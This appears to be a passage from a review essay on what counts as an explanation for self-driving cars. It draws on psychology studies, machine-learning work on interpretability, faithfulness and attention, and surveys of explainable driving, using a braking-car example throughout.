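Dennett defends the stance by its success in prediction, and C predicts poorly, since the car kept its speed beside the truck once the brake lights were gone. "To avoid hitting the car in front" is an explanation from the same stance, and it fits all three runs. The runs are therefore evidence against the particular purpose C assigns, but not against explaining the car by a purpose.

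### From psychology to artificial intelligence

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought these ideas into AI research with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, journal version 2019), a survey of the social sciences. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) summarizes his view that explanations are inherently contrastive, selective and social. They are selective because they give priority to a few of the many possible causes, and social because the explainer shapes them for a particular person.

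Experiments support all three claims. The evidence for contrast is good. Hilton reports several studies in which participants' causal judgements mostly matched a model that compares an event with cases where it did not occur, though a later analysis found that the model could not fully account for them. The work on unusual conditions supports selection. For the social claim, *Attribution in conversational context* examines how shared knowledge affects the explanations people give. Surprisingly, people who closely monitor how they come across were no more likely than others to fit an explanation to what the questioner knew, and may have been less likely.

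"Inherently" is a generalisation, because in the studies Hilton reviews, people typically read a few lines about someone like Paul or John and judged why he had acted. Applying these findings to the design of AI systems requires assuming that people want from a machine what they want from each other, and that they are better off when they get it. The older experiments tested neither assumption. Gyevnar and colleagues complain that researchers inspired by Miller have put great effort into algorithms for causal explanation but have seldom checked the results with users.

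### Asking people to explain a car

Gyevnar and colleagues studied how people explain what cars do. They sort explanations into four "explanatory modes": teleological, mechanistic, counterfactual and descriptive. Descriptive explanations only restate what happened, such as "the car stopped because it ground to a halt". In their instructions to participants, they call counterfactual explanations "contrastive", which is not what Hilton or Lipton mean by contrast.

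They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one car in blue. In one, a building hides a crossing as the blue car turns right. The car slows, then stops for two pedestrians. In another, a ball rolls out from behind a truck, the car brakes sharply, and a child appears. Others involve merging, overtaking and roundabouts.

In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of the animations and learned where the blue car was heading. The text called it a "self-driving car" for half of them and a "car" for the other half. They responded to four prompts about each animation. The examples below paraphrase answers about the hidden crossing, each with the quality score out of 5 that other people later gave it.

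| Mode | Prompt | A highly rated answer | A poorly rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Describe the actions of the blue car" | Not rated | Not rated |
| Teleological | Explain why the blue car, on the way to its goal, "took these actions over different actions" | To obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | "Explain how the blue car was influenced in the scenario to take these actions" | Two waiting pedestrians and a right-angle turn made it slow (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
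| Counterfactual | "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions" | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and maybe hit someone (2.13) |

After the researchers removed unusable answers, 1,347 remained. Of these, 361 were descriptions, and the other 986 went to a second study with 382 new participants. Each participant watched one animation, without learning the car's destination, and judged 13 explanations of it. This produced 5,222 annotations, about five per explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues published the whole collection as HEADD, short for Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions.

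The raters first said how much an explanation would help them and why they might want one, but the published analysis doesn't use those answers. For each explanation they then judged:

- how much it was about the blue car's goals, desires or intentions
- how much it was about the actions of other road users
- how much it was about the road layout or traffic laws
- how many causes it mentioned
- whether it was contrastive, yes or no
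- how far they agreed that it had sufficient detail, was satisfying, seemed complete, and "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the self-driving car"

All of these used five-point scales except the count and the yes-or-no question. Scores for detail, satisfaction and completeness correlated so closely (above 0.8) that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

They had three hypotheses:

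- **H1.** People will rate answers to the teleological prompt above answers to the counterfactual prompt.
- **H2.** The more purpose people see in an explanation, the more it will satisfy them.
- **H3.** Where people see the same amount of purpose, an explanation of an autonomous car will satisfy them less than an explanation of a human driver.

The results supported H1 and H2 but went against H3. For H1, the table shows each prompt's advantage over the counterfactual prompt, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These advantages are coefficients from a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters, explanations and scenarios.

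| Outcome | Teleological prompt | Mechanistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.09 [0.05, 0.13] | 0.10 [0.05, 0.14] |
| Trust | 0.04 [−0.01, 0.09] | 0.04 [0.01, 0.08] |

The advantage in quality is small, whether its unit is a point on the scale or a standard deviation, but its interval excludes zero. The mechanistic prompt did just as well as the teleological one. For trust, the interval for the teleological prompt includes zero, and Gyevnar and colleagues call this evidence weak.

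To test H2, they predicted quality from the features raters perceived in each explanation, then left out one feature at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without road layout and traffic laws, and 14,108 without the actions of other road users. Leaving out purpose therefore worsened the prediction most, and the same was true for trust. Raters also gave higher scores to answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts when they saw more purpose in them.

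For H3, explanations showed no detectable difference in quality (*p* = 0.44) or perceived purpose (*p* = 0.40) between writers who believed the car drove itself and writers who believed a person was driving. Bayes factors of 0.02 mean that the data were about 50 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. But the researchers varied the label only for the writers. In the second study, every rater read questions that called the car self-driving, so no rater judged an explanation while believing that the driver was human. The result is good evidence that people write similar explanations for both kinds of driver, but it doesn't show whether they judge those explanations by the same standard.

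The free text also shows how readily people think in terms of purpose. Although the prompt asked only what the car did, Gyevnar and colleagues found phrases such as "to let" and "in order to" in 138 of the 361 descriptions (38%). That figure may be too high, because some phrases on their list, such as "need to", don't always express a purpose. The raters judged that 719 of the other 986 answers mixed at least two modes.

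### Whether people really prefer purposes

Gyevnar and colleagues present the gap between teleological and counterfactual explanations as their main finding. Part of that gap may come from the prompts. For the counterfactual explanations, participants were asked for changes to the scenario and told that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. They were not asked why the car did what it did. The raters then scored their answers as explanations of "why the self-driving car behaved as it did". If Hilton is right that a question and its answer belong together, this procedure separated them. An excellent answer to "what would make the car act differently?" could get a poor score because the raters were judging it as an answer to a different question.

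The teleological prompt, however, included a request for a reason. It was also a contrastive question in Hilton's sense, because it was about why the car took these actions "over different actions". Its advantage could come from the request for a reason, the contrast or the mention of a goal, and the experiment doesn't separate the three. The request is a likely source of much of the gap, since the mechanistic prompt also included a request for an explanation and did equally well without mentioning a goal.

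Counterfactuals can also express purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians", which gives a reason for stopping by changing the car's action. Their prompt was meant to elicit counterfactuals that change the cause instead, as in "if the pedestrians were not crossing the road, the car would not have stopped", and H1 is a finding about this second kind.

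H2 is better evidence about purpose itself because it holds across the prompts, but it also has weaknesses. The same people rated how much purpose an explanation contained and how good it was, and a person who likes an explanation may rate it higher on every scale. The writers also knew the car's destination and the raters did not, so an explanation that mentioned it told the raters something new. By Grice's rules, they should have valued that information whatever they thought of purposes in general.

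Longer explanations also scored higher, but length cannot account for H1. Answers to the counterfactual prompt were the longest, averaging 24.61 words, yet scored lowest.

More important for driving research, the ratings are all opinions, and nobody had to predict the car's next move. Gyevnar and colleagues say it remains an open question whether teleological explanations would help people make such predictions. The researchers also designed the blue car's movements in animation software, to illustrate concerns such as safety or saving time. The explanations in HEADD could therefore be more or less plausible, but there was no driving policy they could be faithful to. In most scenarios, the obvious reason was the one the designers intended. In the braking case, however, the obvious reason is wrong, and HEADD contains no evidence on how people rate explanations once they learn that a plausible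 one is wrong.

Earlier experiments by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) favoured counterfactuals. Participants saw an app's verdicts on whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, based on five facts about each drinker, such as their weight and how much they had drunk. For 16 cases, some participants read causal explanations ("because she drank few units of alcohol") and others read counterfactual ones ("if she had drunk more units"). Other participants saw the same cases with the facts renamed as unfamiliar chemical properties. In the first experiment, with 177 people, those who read counterfactuals found the explanations more helpful in both settings.

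However, they did not predict the app's verdicts on new cases any better. In a second experiment, participants decided for themselves whether to drive or to handle the chemical, and those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app somewhat more often. This time the difference in helpfulness fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). When Celar and Byrne made the app give wrong verdicts with matching wrong explanations, the preference for counterfactuals disappeared.

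Gyevnar and colleagues reply that such studies used very simple algorithms and counterfactuals that changed one fact. They argue that a self-driving car is complex enough for people to see it as an agent, and that people explain agents by their goals. This is plausible and fits the purposive phrases in the descriptions. But HEADD did not include a simple system for comparison, and complexity is only one of the differences between the two sets of experiments. Celar and Byrne wrote the sentences themselves and kept the content the same, so mainly the wording differed, while the writers for HEADD chose their own content. A direct test would compare people's ratings of "it slowed because the car ahead showed brake lights" and "it would have kept its speed if the car ahead had not shown brake lights".

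### How people would rate the four explanations

Based on HEADD, C would probably score highest of the four because it is the only one that states a purpose. A and B would follow, and D would come last because it takes the form raters liked least. All four might score poorly next to HEADD's best answers, which were much longer.

Raters might score the true sentence "without the brake lights it would have kept its speed" as low as D, which is false, because the two have the same form. Among the high-scoring explanations, they would have no grounds for placing C below "to avoid hitting the car in front", since both state a purpose and suit the video. Yet the engineers' runs are evidence against C and are consistent with the alternative.

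Lombrozo's review suggests that an explanation guides what people expect in new cases. A researcher could therefore distinguish these explanations by giving each participant one of the sentences and asking what the car will do at the next hidden crossing if no brake lights are on ahead. People who believed A, C or D would expect it to slow. People who read B, or who read that the car slowed to avoid hitting the one in front, would have no reason to expect that, and the car did keep its speed in the engineers' third run.

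## What machine-learning researchers mean by an explanation

Unlike psychologists, machine-learning researchers usually want to know about the driving software itself. They think an explanation should make a model understandable. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using numbers derived from data. Their papers use "interpretable", "transparent", "complete" and "faithful" in overlapping ways, even though a model or an explanation can have one of these qualities without the others.

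### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), not the philosopher Lipton who wrote about the spark and the oxygen, complained that papers declare models interpretable without defining the word. He argued that models are usually tested by comparing their predictions with the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something this comparison leaves out. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The prediction matched the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

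Lipton divides what people call interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance by proving that it will settle on a single solution. A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision, as a sentence, a heat map or a set of similar cases, and it need not show how the model works.

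Some researchers call post-hoc explanation "justification", a usage that *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) traces to Biran and Cotton. In everyday English, a justification is a reason a decision was right. Explanation C, "to be able to stop if someone stepped out", would justify the braking in that sense, even though the engineers' runs are evidence against it as an account of the policy.

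Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability needs a specific definition, but researchers can meet this requirement by picking a definition their system already satisfies. By his own definitions, a long list of rules can be less transparent than a small neural network, because nobody could work through the whole list. He also asks researchers to state the purpose of a post-hoc explanation and show that the explanation achieves it, but he doesn't say what evidence would be enough.

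### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. They argue that people need it when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. People don't need explanations from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its errors are minor or long use has shown that it works. Driving is different because engineers cannot list every situation in which a car might fail. An explanation can expose a gap between what they specified and what they wanted.

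This argument holds only if the explanation is faithful, because a false explanation such as A would hide the gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation for explanations, and the table applies them to the braking case.

| Level | Who does what | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Engineers receive A or B and try to find the defect in the policy |
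| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Volunteers read A or B and predict whether the car will slow at another hidden crossing |
| Functionally grounded | No people take part, and a formula stands in for quality | A program counts the words in each explanation and prefers the shorter one |

For application-grounded studies, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with explanations people write for the same task. For human-grounded studies, they suggest asking participants to choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or name a change that would alter it. The ratings in HEADD are human-grounded, as are the predictions Celar and Byrne asked for in their experiments with the drink-driving app.

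A result at one level holds at another only under certain assumptions. Before relying on a formula, researchers need evidence from people that it tracks what helps those people. Short explanations may well be easier to use, but the word count in the table ranks A above B only because A has five words and B has six.

A simplified task must also share the factors that determine whether explanations work in the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that these may include whether the question is about one decision or the system's general behaviour, how much time people have, how expert they are, and what the specification leaves out. A volunteer who studies B at a desk has far more time than a driver who must decide at once whether to take over, so B could work in the simplified task and fail in the real one.

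Doshi-Velez and Kim present these factors as hypotheses. To find out which ones matter, they propose a large grid with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well the method helped people do the task. Researchers could then use statistical analysis to find tasks with similar needs. Filling the grid would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

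### Understandable or complete

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, argue that interpretability is not enough. They call a description interpretable if it is simple enough for its reader and uses words the reader knows. They call it complete if it accurately describes how the system operates, and more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. ResNet, a network that classifies images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image. A list of every parameter and operation would be complete but not interpretable.

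Gilpin and colleagues conclude that explanations tend to gain interpretability at the expense of completeness, or the reverse, and that researchers should test a method at several points between the two extremes. Researchers could do this with LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model near that input. To explain why a driving policy braked, LIME might hide different patches of the camera image and give a large weight to the patch showing another car's brake lights. Including more patches in the sum can make it match the policy more closely, but also makes it harder to read.

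They also argue that it is unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

The trade-off is much less severe for a simple system, since an explanation of a three-rule planner can be both complete and readable. The definition also has a problem, because a statement can predict a system's behaviour without describing how the system operates. "It slows for a hidden crossing or for brake lights" predicts both versions of the cautious car perfectly, but it omits that one of them checks for hidden crossings only when it finds no brake lights.

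Other researchers use "completeness" differently. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a model's behaviour. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) uses the word for whether the same prediction has further explanations not yet found, and argues that existing evaluations cannot determine this.

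### What tests of faithfulness assume

When Jacovi and Goldberg looked for a formal definition of faithfulness, they found only a variety of tests, which rest on three assumptions:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they always decide alike.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should not switch from the brake lights to the truck between two nearly identical camera frames while the car does the same thing.
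3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the parts that an explanation highlights should therefore change the decision, and keeping only those parts should preserve it.

Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them, and the cautious cars are a counterexample to the first and third. The first fails because the two planners make the same decisions by different steps. The third fails for both planners because the truck affects the car's speed only when the brake lights are off.

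They also advise against scoring faithfulness by comparing explanations with human-written answers. Such answers reflect what people think the model should have done, but a good method must also explain the model's mistakes. In the braking case, a human observer might well write A, and a method that correctly produced B would score lower.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and claim that people cannot supply correct explanations for this purpose. That is too strong, since researchers can build a system whose rules they know, such as a rule-based planner, and check whether an explanation method recovers those rules. But success there would not show that the method works on an end-to-end network. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reports that the faithfulness of methods that rank input features varies with the task and the model, and cites theoretical work suggesting that faithful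 rankings may be impossible. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's call to judge faithfulness by degree, although they left others to work out a scale.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Another response is to avoid models that nobody can follow, which researchers call black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends this wherever errors can do serious harm, as in medicine and criminal justice. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

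Even close agreement with a model's outputs would not make an explanation faithful. US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a model of COMPAS scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores of a program that does not.

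Her case also depends on simple models being accurate enough. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of just three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suspects that this is common. She argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

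Driving is a hard case for this argument because the input is camera images, whereas CORELS works on tables of meaningful facts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability has no clear definition there. She offers as a way forward a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. A head that resembles a clay-coloured sparrow's, for example, counts as evidence for that species. Such networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on. But naming a bird in a still photograph is much easier than choosing a trajectory in moving traffic, and the network's measure of resemblance is also learned. In a modular pipeline, engineers could follow Rudin's advice for the planner and still use a black box for perception.

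Jacovi and Goldberg object more generally that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, a component that lost this reputation when researchers tested it.

### The dispute over attention

Attention is a component that controls how much each part of an input contributes to the next step of a network's calculation. For example, a network that judges whether a film review is positive might turn each word into a list of numbers and give each list a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the output layer receives the weighted sum of the lists. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the words with the largest weights as the reason for the network's judgment. Driving researchers have made similar maps of camera images.

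Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on film reviews, news articles, medical records and other texts. They reasoned that faithful attention should agree with other measures of importance, and that moving it to different words should change the output.

They ranked the words in each text by attention and compared the result with two other rankings, one by gradient (how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's input) and one by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, *τ* averaged 0.37 for IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball.

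The main network in these tests was an LSTM that read each text word by word in both directions. Each *h*ₜ therefore contains information about other words, so a large weight on "waste" may partly reflect the words around it. A simpler network that processed each word separately gave a *τ* of about 0.65 for the film reviews.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, which often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", and the network's score was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map does not show why the model made its prediction. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as medical records that showed diabetes,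 where a few words seem to be enough to identify the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the part of the network that computes them, and had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on LSTMs.

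In one test, they gave every word the same weight. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the network's F1 score only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. They argued that a network that does not need attention cannot help decide whether attention explains anything. In another test, they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary for that reason alone. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising for those records.

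They then trained complete networks to copy the original network's outputs while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights could not move as far from the originals without changing the output as Jain and Wallace's had.

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores on two sets of medical records and two of film reviews.

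| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four sets, the original weights helped the simpler network the most or came within 0.001 of the best result. The alternative weights did much worse on three of them. The diabetes result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network that supplied the alternative weights was less accurate than the original, with an F1 score of 0.690 against 0.775.

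Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation. If it means a plausible account of a decision, several can be acceptable at once, so finding a second set of attention weights does not discredit the first. Researchers would have to ask people whether the account is plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If it means a faithful account of which words were responsible for the output, very different weights that produce the same output are a problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter found such weights themselves and warned researchers against treating attention as the one true account.

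Besides using different definitions, the two papers disagree about whether weights that no trained network produced are a fair alternative. The test with the simpler network shows that the original weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task, which is different from showing plausibility or faithfulness. Another network could benefit from that information even if the original one hardly relied on it.

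According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance to see how soon the decision changed. They found that attention combined with gradients was a better guide to importance than attention alone. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks with alternative attention weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different weights for these tasks. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about attention when other measures of importance exist, though those measures also have problems with faithfulness.

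*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (December 2025) still describes the usefulness of attention as a matter of debate. Its model assigns attention weights to the sentences of a legal case, and the paper tests these weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. One applied paper is limited evidence of what researchers think, but it suggests that the general question was still open going into 2026. The procedure is sensible because it treats an attention map as a hypothesis about one model and then tests it. The 2019 results came from LSTMs with one layer of attention, so they may not apply to driving VLAs, whose language models have many.

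### Explaining the model and explaining the event

Rudin points out that machine-learning researchers use "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not how the world works. In the braking case, an explanation of the model describes how the driving policy responds to its input, by slowing for brake lights and ignoring the truck. An explanation of the event covers why the car slowed on that street at that moment, which may include causes outside the software.

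The case as described leaves open why the car ahead was braking. Suppose its driver braked because the truck hid the crossing from her. Then the truck helped cause the self-driving car to slow, through the other driver and her brake lights. If the street had been the same but without the truck, she would have driven on and the self-driving car would have kept its speed. A and even D would then be true as explanations of the event.

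Both would still be wrong as explanations of the model, because the policy slows just as sharply without the truck as long as the brake lights are on. B is correct either way, although as an explanation of the event it leaves out why the lights came on. An engineer who wants to repair the policy should therefore reject A, while an investigator who wants to know how the truck affected traffic may need it. Editing the recorded input can only test the claim about the model. To test the claim about the event, researchers would have to simulate the whole street without the truck, including how the other driver responds to the clear view.

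## The definitions adopted by surveys of explainable driving

Researchers surveying explainable driving have to define an explanation before they can choose which papers to include. Five surveys published between 2021 and 2025 use different definitions. Three are from 2021: those of Omeiza and colleagues and Zablocki and colleagues, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues). The other two are *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) and *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025).

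The table compares the surveys' definitions. Its last column shows how each one applies to the four explanations of the braking case: (A) "A truck hid the crossing", (B) "The car ahead showed brake lights", (C) "To be able to stop if someone stepped out" and (D) "Without the truck it would have kept its speed".

| Survey | What an explanation is | Where the definition comes from | Must it be true of the system? | Which of A to D qualify |
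|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omeiza and colleagues | Intelligible information presented as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome | A general sense of their own, chosen over those of psychology, philosophy and AI | No | All four |
| Zablocki and colleagues | Something both interpretable and complete | Machine learning | Yes | B, or none if "complete" means exhaustive |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | No single definition; "explainable" and "interpretable" mean the same | Several disciplines, plus the categories of Omeiza and colleagues | They don't say | All four in practice |
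| Kuznietsov and colleagues | An added output in the form of an explanation, which should convey the reasoning | Explainable AI | No | All four |
| Tekkesinoglu and colleagues | A mechanism for making the car more transparent | Research on trust and on how people interact with machines | They don't say | B if it must help people predict the car, otherwise all four |

### Whether an explanation has to be true

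Omeiza and colleagues note that psychology, philosophy and AI define explanation differently, and they adopt a more general definition. They define an explanation as a piece of information presented intelligibly, in text, speech or pictures, as a reason or part of a reason for "an outcome, event or an effect". A false reason can meet all these conditions, so D qualifies as an explanation, as does B.

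The definition also covers explanations of the driving policy and of the event on the street, and it does not require a speaker to say which she means.

Omeiza and colleagues care about faithfulness, but they do not require it for something to count as an explanation. They point out that most driving datasets contain video of the street but no record of the car's internal state, and they doubt that explanation methods designed with such data will be very faithful.

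The strictest wording comes from Zablocki and colleagues, who take from Gilpin and colleagues the idea that an explanation should be both interpretable and complete. They add a definition by Doshi-Velez and Kortz, who call an explanation a description, in terms a person can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions:

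- Which factors mattered most?
- If one particular factor had been different, would the outcome have been different too?
- Why did cases that look alike lead to different outcomes, or cases that look different lead to the same one?

B answers the first question. It also answers the third, for the engineers' runs with and without the brake lights. D has the right form for the second question but gives the wrong answer.

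Zablocki and colleagues describe completeness in two ways. In their text, it means how accurately an explanation describes the system's inner workings, but in their summary diagram of terms, it means exhaustiveness. B is accurate but far from exhaustive, so it is complete only in the first sense.

They also depart from their own standard by including "persuasive explanations" in their list of what end-users need. Elsewhere they warn that explanations produced after a decision may persuade users without accurately revealing how the system works, which describes C fairly well. A passenger could therefore receive C under their scheme even though C fails their definition.

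Atakishiyev and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. They give psychological, sociotechnical and philosophical reasons for wanting explanations. The philosophical reason is that an explanation can supply information about the causal history of an action, which is almost word for word Lewis's account of explanation. They present this information as a benefit of explanations, not as a condition for counting as one. They then sort explanations by form into images, texts and scores for the importance of each input.

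Kuznietsov and colleagues object to this kind of interchange. They separate five properties that, they say, people often confuse:

- **Interpretability.** The system is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand its output and the causal process that produced it.
- **Explainability.** The system adds a further output that has the syntactic form of an explanation. This should communicate the reasoning behind the main output, but may not accurately reflect what caused it.
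- **Justifiability.** Someone can explain why an output was good, without necessarily explaining how the system computed it.
- **Traceability.** An outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output.
- **Transparency.** People can understand the system and make informed use of it, with the help of documentation, standards and risk assessments as well as explanations.

Under these definitions, a planner with three rules and no text output is interpretable but not explainable. A VLA that writes a reasoning trace is explainable even if the trace has no bearing on the trajectory, though the model is far too complex to be interpretable. The distinction is useful because anyone who treats the two words as synonyms could move from "this model explains itself" to "people can follow how this model decides" without noticing that the second claim needs separate evidence.

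In the braking case, all four sentences have the form of an explanation, so a car that displayed any of them would count as explainable. Sentence C again seems the best fit for a justification. Traceability is a property of the system, so no single sentence could provide it.

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues define explanations by their purpose, which is to promote transparency "to give a sense of control and acceptance". Transparency here means the degree to which people can observe and predict the car's operations. B fits the transparency part of this definition better because it helps a passenger predict what the car will do, whereas C fits the second part better because it mainly gives her a sense of control.

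They then divide explanations into user-centric and technical-centric ones. User-centric explanations use simple language and pictures, and researchers usually assess them through user studies. Technical-centric explanations deal with sensor data and algorithms, and researchers assess them with quantitative metrics. Under this division, a research team could write C, test it on volunteers in a simulator and publish the results without running the car's driving policy.

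### How the definition changes what a survey counts

In September 2023, Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained "XAI" or a word beginning with "expla" or "interp", together with words for self-driving cars and for safety or trust. This search filtered papers by their authors' choice of words before any definition of explanation was applied. It would have missed a paper that presented heat maps of a steering network but called them "visualisations" throughout.

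The search produced 256 papers on methods and 17 on general frameworks, not counting duplicates. The reviewers kept those that were motivated at least partly by safety or trust and proposed something concrete, such as a system, an algorithm or a framework. They then narrowed the set to 84 by dropping papers that did not try to address any of the five properties, were not mainly about autonomous driving, or did not deal with perception, prediction, planning or control.

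A paper needed only one of five properties to be included, so the 84 papers vary widely in what they offer. Kuznietsov and colleagues sort them into five categories. The last two columns of the table below show what would probably happen to each category under a stricter rule.

| Category | What the papers offer | If an explanation must give someone a reason for what the car did | If an explanation must be faithful |
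|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | A component whose steps people can follow | Stays only if somebody turns the steps into a reason | Stays, for that component |
| Surrogate model | A simple model that imitates a black box | Mostly stays | Stays only with evidence that it matches how the black box decides |
| Auxiliary explanation | Intermediate information from the model, alongside its main output | Mostly stays | Stays only with evidence that this information affected the output |
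| Interpretable monitoring | A readable program that checks a black box for safety as it runs | Stays only if it also says why the car acted | Goes, as an account of the black box |
| Interpretable validation | Readable programs that control agents in tests of self-driving cars | Goes | Goes |

Interpretable validation contains five papers, so either rule would leave at most 79. How many others would be excluded depends on what each paper tested. Surrogates would be especially likely to fail a faithfulness requirement, since Kuznietsov and colleagues write that it is difficult to quantify how faithfully a surrogate represents the original model. They add that the features a method ranks as important must not be confused with causes, because one can often change those features without changing the output.

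A strict rule would also exclude useful work, such as monitoring. Suppose a monitor had flagged the engineers' third run, in which the car passed the truck without slowing, with the warning "approaching a hidden crossing too fast". The warning would be true and useful to an engineer, but it would explain why the monitor raised an alarm rather than why the policy didn't slow the car.

Even careful definitions do not settle every case. Kuznietsov and colleagues call an algorithm interpretable by design if its design reveals the causal relationship between input and output. They include in this category a neural network that detects sun glare, whose developers calculated heat maps afterwards with Grad-CAM, a general technique for marking the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. That looks like an explanation added to a black box, which the category was meant to exclude.

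Atakishiyev and colleagues include even more work because they have no definition to apply. Among their vision-based explanations is a network by Hofmarcher and colleagues that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class, and the results they quote for it measure its accuracy at this task. Such a network would label the truck, the crossing and the car ahead. Its output would be a good record of what the system detected, but it would not show which of the three made the autonomous car slow down.

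The selection by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues leans towards studies of people. They searched Google Scholar for work from 2018 to 2023 and reduced 169 papers to 135 by removing duplicates, papers that presented only a conceptual framework, and papers with no element of explainability or transparency. Their survey could include an experiment that showed passengers sentences A to D and proposed no new system. Kuznietsov and colleagues would exclude the same experiment because their review requires a concrete proposal.

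Only 67 of the 135 papers stated whom the explanations were for:

| Intended explainee | Papers |
|---|---|
| Driver | 32 |
| Passenger | 8 |
| Driver and passenger | 7 |
| Pedestrian | 16 |
| Other vehicles | 4 |

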